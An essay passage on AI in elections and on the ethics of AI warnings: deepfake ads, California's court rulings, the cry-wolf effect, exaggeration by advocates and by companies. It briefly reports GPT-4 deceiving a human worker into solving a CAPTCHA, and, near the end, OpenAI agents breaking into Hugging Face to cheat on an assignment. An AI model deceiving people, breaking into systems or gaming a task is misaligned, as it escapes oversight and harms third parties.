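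The project finds these ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and staff who spot AI visuals, so it must miss the most convincing unlabelled ones. More thorough searching may account for some of the growth, but it can't explain an increase of this size. Still, AI ads made up less than 2 per cent of the more than $10 billion that campaigns and outside groups spent on advertising.

Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, ran one of the best-known ads against his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. According to Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, the ad showed a realistic Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis to say that God was nonbinary. The ad put remarks Talarico had really made into an absurd scene, and a notice disclosed the use of AI after 20 seconds.

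Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Talarico, who won, was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. His victory is weak evidence that the ads failed, because Republicans lost badly up and down the ballot, and he might have won by more without the ads. But it doesn't support the idea that deepfakes can decide an election. To measure the ads' effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and didn't see them.

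The people who predicted a flood in 2024 were therefore wrong about the date and partly right about the quantity. They also misjudged the source, at least for the fakes that researchers can trace. The warnings had emphasised foreign agents and anonymous tricksters, whereas the ads of 2026 came from American political groups that paid to show them. (A count of paid ads would of course leave out an anonymous video that spread by itself.)

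*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports a different worry among some experts, that voters will start to doubt what is real. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was an AI fake. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit politicians get from such claims. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested for it in survey experiments with over 15,000 Americans. Dismissing a true scandal as misinformation helped politicians keep support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen a video of it.

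In experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski and colleagues found that people who had read warnings about deepfakes were more likely to disbelieve real political videos and no better at recognising fake ones. The Knight Institute paper *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarmist talk about AI and elections could also lead to poor laws and reduce trust in democracy.

### California's two laws

Fifteen states passed laws on AI-generated election misinformation in 2024, bringing the total to 20, according to R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*. California's laws went furthest. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video, and Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos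 should be illegal. Newsom signed California's bills on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day.

AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing deceptive content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances in the 120 days before an election. It allowed parody only with a label in text as large as the largest on the screen, and Kohls complained that this would leave no room for the video. The law would not have covered a flattering fake like Suharto's endorsement.

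On 2 October 2024, about two weeks after California's AB 2839 took effect, Judge John Mendez suspended all of it except a requirement that audio messages disclose any alteration. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) then ruled against the whole law on 29 August 2025. The First Amendment protects much false speech, and a state that restricts political speech because of its content has to show that nothing milder would work, which California failed to do. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the judge as accepting that deepfakes "arguably pose significant risks to electoral integrity", but concluding that "California cannot preemptively sterilize political content".

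AB 2655 applied to platforms instead, and would have made social media companies remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). On 5 August 2025 Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, so he didn't need to consider free speech. The ruling covered only X Corp. and Rumble, two of the companies that had sued, according to Courthouse News. But California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider of an interactive computer service, which in practice means every platform.

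California appealed in September 2025. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the answer, which defends the ruling on AB 2655, followed in March, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page by Kohls's lawyers. A neutral case record, also titled *Kohls v. Bonta* (Pollard, 2025), still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026. The appeal had evidently not overturned the two rulings by August, when the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) was presenting them as victories.

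These laws failed because they restricted too much and, in the case of AB 2655, because Congress had already legislated. The exaggerated forecast was not the reason, since the judge was willing to assume the danger was serious. But the forecast probably contributed to the haste. The legislature made AB 2839 effective immediately, seven weeks before the presidential election. With a few more months, it might have written a narrower law.

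In January 2025, in the first court test of Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, a judge refused to suspend the law because it did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies and a state legislator who had joined his suit had waited too long. Neither reason settles whether the ban is constitutional. The judge also threw out a statement in support of the law by a Stanford expert on misinformation, because it cited articles that ChatGPT had made up.

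### Labels instead of bans

*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, counts more than 30 states with some kind of law on AI in political advertising by June 2026, most commonly a rule that requires a label. Label rules are easier to defend in court than bans because a campaign can still say what it wants, though in many states nobody has yet challenged them. Kohls's suit did not challenge AB 2355, another law in the California package, which makes political committees label their AI ads. The failure of AB 2839's parody rule suggests that courts can also reject a label requirement if the label is so large that it ruins the message.

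Enforcement has barely begun. OPB (2026) reports that Oregon is using Jonathan Lockwood, who posted many AI videos and lost a Republican congressional primary in May, as the test case for its 2024 disclosure law. Texas punishes fakes with up to a year in jail, but KEYT points out that this applies only to those published within 30 days of an election, so a video that circulates all summer is legal. In California, FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites the unlabelled videos of a candidate named Pratt, which needed no disclosure if he didn't intend them to harm an opponent or deceive voters.

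Many campaigns don't disclose their use of AI. In May 2026, 48 per cent of the ads the Wesleyan project had found carried an AI disclaimer. By October, more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos had none, according to a report that Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

Labels also address only part of the harm. The Paxton ad carried a notice that its scene was synthetic, but it could still give viewers a false impression of what Talarico believed. And R Street points out that nearly all the state laws protect candidates but don't cover lies about the election process, such as a false polling date.

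Some errors of that kind come from chatbots rather than deepfakes. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises an audit in which AI systems correctly answered most questions about when, where and how to vote 92 to 95 per cent of the time, and did worse in Spanish than in English. Only 8 per cent of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election, so the harm was probably small, but labels on campaign ads don't address it.

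Older rules that don't mention AI worked quite well against the Biden robocall. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

### Does crying wolf make people stop listening?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. The best measurements of it come from weather warnings. About 75 per cent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which gives people in stormy areas good reason to start ignoring them.

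*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared casualties in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. When an area's rate was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average area and one worse than five in six others, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. These differences are large, though areas with more false alarms may also differ in other ways that the statistics did not capture.

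*Cry Wolf Effect?* used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found much less reason to worry about false alarms. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter, and residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. An earlier survey had found that the actual rate did predict people's reported response, even though they misjudged the rate. Casualty figures are better evidence here because what people tell a researcher doesn't always match what they do.

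Laboratory work suggests that the effect is real but that small changes in the false-alarm rate make little difference. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. Salting the roads cost money, but failing to salt them on a freezing night cost much more. Some groups got far more false alarms than others. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly had no significant effect on decisions or compliance. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

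These percentages don't carry over directly to politics. Tornado warnings come from one agency, the same people hear many of them, and everyone knows within about an hour whether a tornado came. Warnings about deepfakes come from think tanks, companies, officials and newspapers, usually before a big election, and people may never agree on whether the predicted harm happened. Because the feedback is less clear, the public will probably lose trust in these warnings more slowly than in tornado warnings.

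The limited evidence fits this. In a Marist poll from March 2026, 85 per cent of Americans expected AI content to spread misinformation in the midterms, so the absence of the predicted deepfake disruption in 2024 had not reassured them. About ten more states passed deepfake laws in the meantime, so legislators had not lost interest either. Under Downs's attention cycle, interest should have faded more than it did, but new fakes kept appearing and may have sustained it.

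Specialists are more likely to keep track of which predictions fail. Kapoor and Narayanan list earlier alarms that came to little: OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back its GPT-2 model, and fears about the 2020 election and the powerful model Meta released in 2023. They also mention a 1912 bill against retouching photographs of people without their consent. They use this record to argue that people should be more skeptical of the next alarm. That is reasonable for claims about election fakes, but the record is very little evidence about whether AI will destroy jobs or escape control. Nobody seems to have measured whether a failed warning about elections makes the public less likely to believe a sound warning about something else.

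### When a warning prevents the disaster

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that the warning prevented it. This claim has some merit for the 2024 elections. That February, 20 technology companies promised to act against deceptive AI content in elections. Google and OpenAI restricted what their chatbots would say about the US election, and OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused over 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before election day. But without further evidence, the claim makes the forecast impossible to disprove, because a disaster would have confirmed it too.

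The year 2000 computer problem shows what further evidence would help. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, while some commentators predicted power cuts, bank failures and worse. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued since then about whether the repairs worked or the danger was imaginary.

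Tests before the deadline are the best evidence that the repairs worked. Engineers set a system's clock forward, watched it fail, repaired it and ran it again, which showed what would have happened without the repair. Systems that nobody repaired properly also show that the fault was real and could do serious harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date changed and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome.

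The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less for the Y2K bug, didn't suffer noticeably more than the United States or Britain, and neither did the many small businesses that had done nothing. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries relied less on computers and that American software companies had already repaired the products they used. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why unprepared small businesses in America did so well. On balance, the warning was right about banks, hospitals and other organisations that depended on dates, but wrong about the collapse of society. Much of the money spent on minor equipment was probably wasted, because it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

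Similar comparisons for deepfakes give the forecasts little support. California's AB 2839 was largely not in force for the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, and no flood of fakes followed there. Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no country that voted that year, whatever its rules, where AI misinformation had as much effect as people had feared. Anyone could also get a fake picture of a candidate from Musk's chatbot, Grok, which refused such requests far less often than ChatGPT did.

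The companies' refusals remain the best candidate for a precaution that worked, but nobody knows what people would have done with those 250,000 pictures. Many probably wanted a joke or a birthday card. OpenAI could read a random sample of the refused requests and count how many asked for something deceptive, which would be the nearest equivalent to setting the clock forward.

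## Whether advocates should use misleading framings

Most of the people who forecast a flood of deepfakes in 2024 seem to have believed what they said. An advocate who knows that the most effective framing is inaccurate faces a harder decision. Few advocates admit to knowingly using such a framing, but the arguments for using one are better than their reputation suggests.

### The case for a useful exaggeration

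Busy officials won't read a careful report about yet another problem, so an inaccurate message that gets their attention may do more good than an accurate one they never hear. Every public statement simplifies. The "ozone hole" is a seasonal thinning of the ozone layer, but hardly anyone wishes that chemists had insisted on the more accurate term. Opponents exaggerate too, as they did when they told Californian developers that SB 1047 could send them to jail for carelessness. A campaign may lose if it responds to such exaggerations with a list of caveats.

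Caution can mislead people as well. Issues in Science and Technology's *Philosopher's Corner* discusses Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of environmental alarm who urged people to rely on facts rather than fear but chose facts that weren't frightening, though his critics could cite many that were. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, argues that climate scientists' reticence left the public badly informed about the worst cases. But both examples support telling people frightening truths, which is much easier to defend than telling them falsehoods.

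The best argument for falsehoods is that delay does harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety law would prevent 500 deaths a year, and that an accurate campaign would win it in six years but a misleading one in four. The misleading campaign would save 1,000 more lives, and an advocate who refused to run it would need a reason that those 1,000 people could accept.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

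The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this conflict in an interview with *Discover* magazine in October 1989. He said that he and his colleagues, as scientists, had promised to tell the whole truth, including every doubt. But as human beings they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which required public support and a lot of media coverage. So they had to "offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

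Critics usually left out that last sentence. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, and quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor so after the issue was printed.

In his reply, Schneider explained that he had been complaining about soundbites, because nobody gets enough time on air to cover both the caveats and the plausible dangers. He rejected the idea that the ends justify the means. He suggested that scientists could use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and back up their short statements with articles and books that set out the caveats. He also wanted them to tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a choice of values.

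This account of what he meant is convincing, although "we have to" was a careless way to describe a pressure he disliked. The first solution is better. Fire insurance is the right kind of metaphor, since people buy it knowing their house probably won't burn down. The second solution does nothing for the many people who hear only the soundbite.

The climate scientists' blog RealClimate describes a "reverse double ethical bind", in which scientists may feel pressure to play down the worst cases and keep people hopeful, because some research suggests that fear is a poor way to engage people in solving long-term problems. Once people suspect scientists of choosing their words for effect, they can't tell whether the risk is greater or smaller than the scientists say.

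### Would the public accept the reason?

Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* paraphrases a test for such cases that the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed in *Lying* (1978). A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Lies work only where people generally trust each other, so a liar free-rides on everyone else's honesty.

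Bok accepted that some lies are justified, but she argued that anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative and weigh the consequences, including the effect on general trust. They should then consult other people, including some with different outlooks, and lie only if a reasonable public would accept their reasons. She thought this consultation was necessary because people planning a lie easily convince themselves that it serves a good cause, and the people they lie to hardly ever agree.

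An unannounced fire drill passes this publicity test, because most employees would agree in advance to an occasional false alarm. A campaign would fail the test if it had to tell voters, "We said AI had already killed thousands because you would have ignored the real danger." The voters could object that they had accepted a law's costs for a made-up reason, and so had never really consented to it. Voters also misunderstand many bills without being misled, but an honest campaign will try to correct those mistakes, while a campaign that planted the misunderstanding has a reason to leave it alone.

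Many misleading framings aren't lies by Bok's definition, but a version of the test still works for them, which is whether the framing would still persuade the audience after they heard the correction. "Ozone hole" would have passed, and so would "killer robots", since the campaigners openly explained why they chose the name. The claim about jail would have failed, because a developer who learned that only people who lied to the state risked prison would have stopped worrying.

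If an advocate knew that a disaster was a year away and that only a lie would prevent it, a reasonable public might well forgive the lie. But advocates of AI policy can rarely know either of these things.

### When the advocate is wrong about the remedy

Critics can notice that a law won't solve a problem only if they know what the problem is. An advocate who misdescribes the harm also loses the criticism that would have exposed a bad remedy.

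This can cancel the benefit of acting sooner. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the safety law in the earlier example is useless. If it is, open debate would reveal this in time for the accurate campaign to win a better law in year six. The misleading campaign would win the useless law in year four, and because people misunderstand the harm, nobody would replace it until year 14, eight years later than under the accurate campaign. That delay would lead to 4,000 more deaths. The expected gain from misleading people is 800 lives (0.8 × 1,000), and the expected loss is also 800 (0.2 × 4,000). On these numbers, advocates would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of their remedy for exaggeration to save lives on average, and few proposals for governing a new technology deserve that much confidence.

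The calculation leaves out lost trust, which mostly harms other people. If 50 groups campaign on AI and one of them exaggerates, that group gets all the extra attention but shares the later disbelief with the other 49. It free rides on them, much as Bok's liar free rides on everyone. The size of this harm is uncertain, because researchers have measured the cry-wolf effect for tornado warnings but not for political ones. But Schneider's opponents used part of one quotation against him for years, and they could have done far more with a memo in which he actually planned to exaggerate.

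Exaggeration by opponents does little to offset exaggeration by advocates. A voter who believes both that AI has turned against humanity and that a safety bill will jail careless programmers holds two false beliefs and is no better able to decide how to vote.

### Warnings that help to sell the product

Companies can also use a campaigner's exaggeration for their own purposes. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that both depends on and adds to the hype about a technology. Vice's podcast *Cyber* applied the idea to AI doom.

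*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) shows how criti-hype can misdirect a law. "Emotion AI" is software that supposedly reads people's feelings from signs such as their faces or voices. Anyone who warns that governments will use it to manipulate whole populations has accepted the seller's claim that it works. The paper calls such concerns "wishful worries" and contrasts them with "actual agonies", such as when an employer rejects a job applicant because the software misread her face. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act concentrated on mass manipulation until advocates drew attention to the real harms. The final law bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

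Some critics think AI companies produce criti-hype about themselves. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* summed up OpenAI's approach as "The paranoia is the marketing." Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who sees a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts people from environmental damage and exploited workers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, and jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can "surely handle some work emails". He thinks a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

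This is plausible, but it needs evidence about customers and investors. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, people who read that AI could end humanity supported AI slightly less than those who read a hopeful sentence. The warnings also displeased some people in business and politics. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the listing, when causing panic could put off investors.

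The more familiar commercial motive is to play danger down. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) describes a "novelty trap", in which investors expect quick results, so researchers exaggerate their progress and say less about safety and reliability. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the idea that AI will wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous". But he sells AI equipment, and Thais notes that in 2017 he said the vision of self-driving cars could be realised "right now".

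### Words with two meanings

Companies can get a similar benefit from a single ambiguous word. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call this practice "glosslighting". A speaker uses a familiar word that also has a narrow technical definition, lets the audience think of the familiar meaning, and falls back on the technical definition when someone objects.

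"Agent" is a good example, because customers take it to mean somebody who takes the initiative, while engineers can use it for a program that repeatedly generates text, calls other software and stores the results until it meets a stopping condition. "Alignment" sounds like harmony with human values, but developers often measure something much narrower, such as how well a model's answers match people's recorded preferences. LaCroix and colleagues argue that such words encourage both hype and panic, because people who think a program has intentions will more readily believe that it is useful and that it could rebel. They also cite marketing research by Tully and colleagues, who found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and suggested that companies might target them.

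On this view, speakers are responsible for any misunderstanding they could have foreseen, even if they didn't intend it, and a footnote or scare quotes don't excuse them. This standard is fair for advertisements but very demanding for scientists, who need short words and can foresee that somebody will misread most of them. "Glosslighting" itself has trouble meeting the standard, because the word evokes gaslighting, which most people understand as deliberate psychological abuse, and a footnote then explains that gaslighting need not be intentional.

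LaCroix and colleagues also claim that hype and panic both serve the accumulation of capital. That doesn't fit Geoffrey Hinton, who left his job at Google in 2023 to warn people about AI.

### Do the companies mean it?

Amodei has rejected the charge of "doom marketing". According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), he said that he discusses possible remedies in every interview, that three-second clips on social media make his warnings look like a stunt, and that one of his essays has five pages on the difference between tasks and jobs. In that essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says he aims to map the risks and start on a plan to defeat them.

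This is Schneider's second solution, with the same weakness. The five pages didn't stop politicians from repeating the unemployment forecast without its conditions.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the best evidence that the warnings are sincere. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Several people also gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left.

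All this makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear to raise their share prices. It is weaker evidence about whether commercial motives affect what executives emphasize, since even sincere executives choose when to speak and which dangers to stress. People in the same company can also have different motives. Alexander quotes a former adviser's recollection of proposing that OpenAI cooperate with rivals on safety. In the adviser's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

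Amodei's statement about Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows why motives are so hard to separate. He writes that AI's "incredible power, as well as its risks" has become undeniable, and cites the security threats that the model revealed. That sentence could help sell the model, but it may also be accurate, and outside experts can check what the model does to computer systems. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that critics who dismiss warnings as advertising misunderstand what is going on. This argument has become more persuasive as models have gained abilities that critics used to call imaginary.

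### Lies, careless repetition and failed forecasts

People who spread a false claim about AI don't all deserve the same blame. Some lie. For example, Thais reports that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on a well-known image recognition test to advertise a better result. Others don't care whether a claim is true, though they leave their audience as badly informed as if they had lied. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* describes company founders this way when their investors urge them to tell the most ambitious story possible.

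Careless repetition is probably more common than either. In one popular story, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out of websites. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's system card, a document about the model's training and failures, left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. The historian Yuval Noah Harari then told nearly the same version as the system card. He is very unlikely to have deceived anyone on purpose, since he was repeating what the developer had published. But anyone who knows about the omission and still tells the story that way is misleading people deliberately.

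An honest forecast that fails is a different case. Suppose someone said in January 2024 that deepfakes had a 30 per cent chance of disrupting an election. The lack of disruption didn't prove them wrong, because their forecast gave that outcome a 70 per cent chance. Forecasters should give the public a probability and a date, and admit it if the date passes without the event. Critics who call every failed forecast a lie give forecasters a reason to stop offering dates.

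### Rewriting a headline

An accurate sentence can often keep the parts of a story that make people care. For example, a misleading headline about the Air Canada chatbot case might be "Rogue AI lies to grieving passenger". An accurate version would be "Air Canada must pay Jake Moffatt about C$800 because its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight."

The rewritten sentence includes the victim's name, the cause of the harm (wrong advice about a fare) and the remedy (the airline pays). It no longer suggests that the chatbot knew the truth and chose to hide it. It also names the company responsible, whereas the original headline would have supported Air Canada's attempt to blame the chatbot. Readers of the rewritten sentence would want companies held responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, while readers of the original might want a law against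 rogue machines, which would not have helped Moffatt.

The accurate version is 23 words long instead of six, so an editor would have to cut it. It also has no villain and is much less alarming, and a dispute over C$800 doesn't sound serious enough for a hearing. An advocate could recover some of the urgency by finding out how many other passengers had received the same advice. In the message tests, jobs and children did better than extinction, which suggests that concrete harms can hold people's attention, though those tests compared different subjects rather than accurate and inaccurate versions of one story.

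This method favours harms that have already happened, because nobody can name a victim of human extinction. An advocate who worries about rogue AI can still name Hugging Face as a victim, describe how OpenAI's agents broke into it to cheat on an assignment, and ask for a rule that companies report such escapes within days. Any claim that such escapes will lead to human extinction is a forecast, and the advocate should say so and give the odds.
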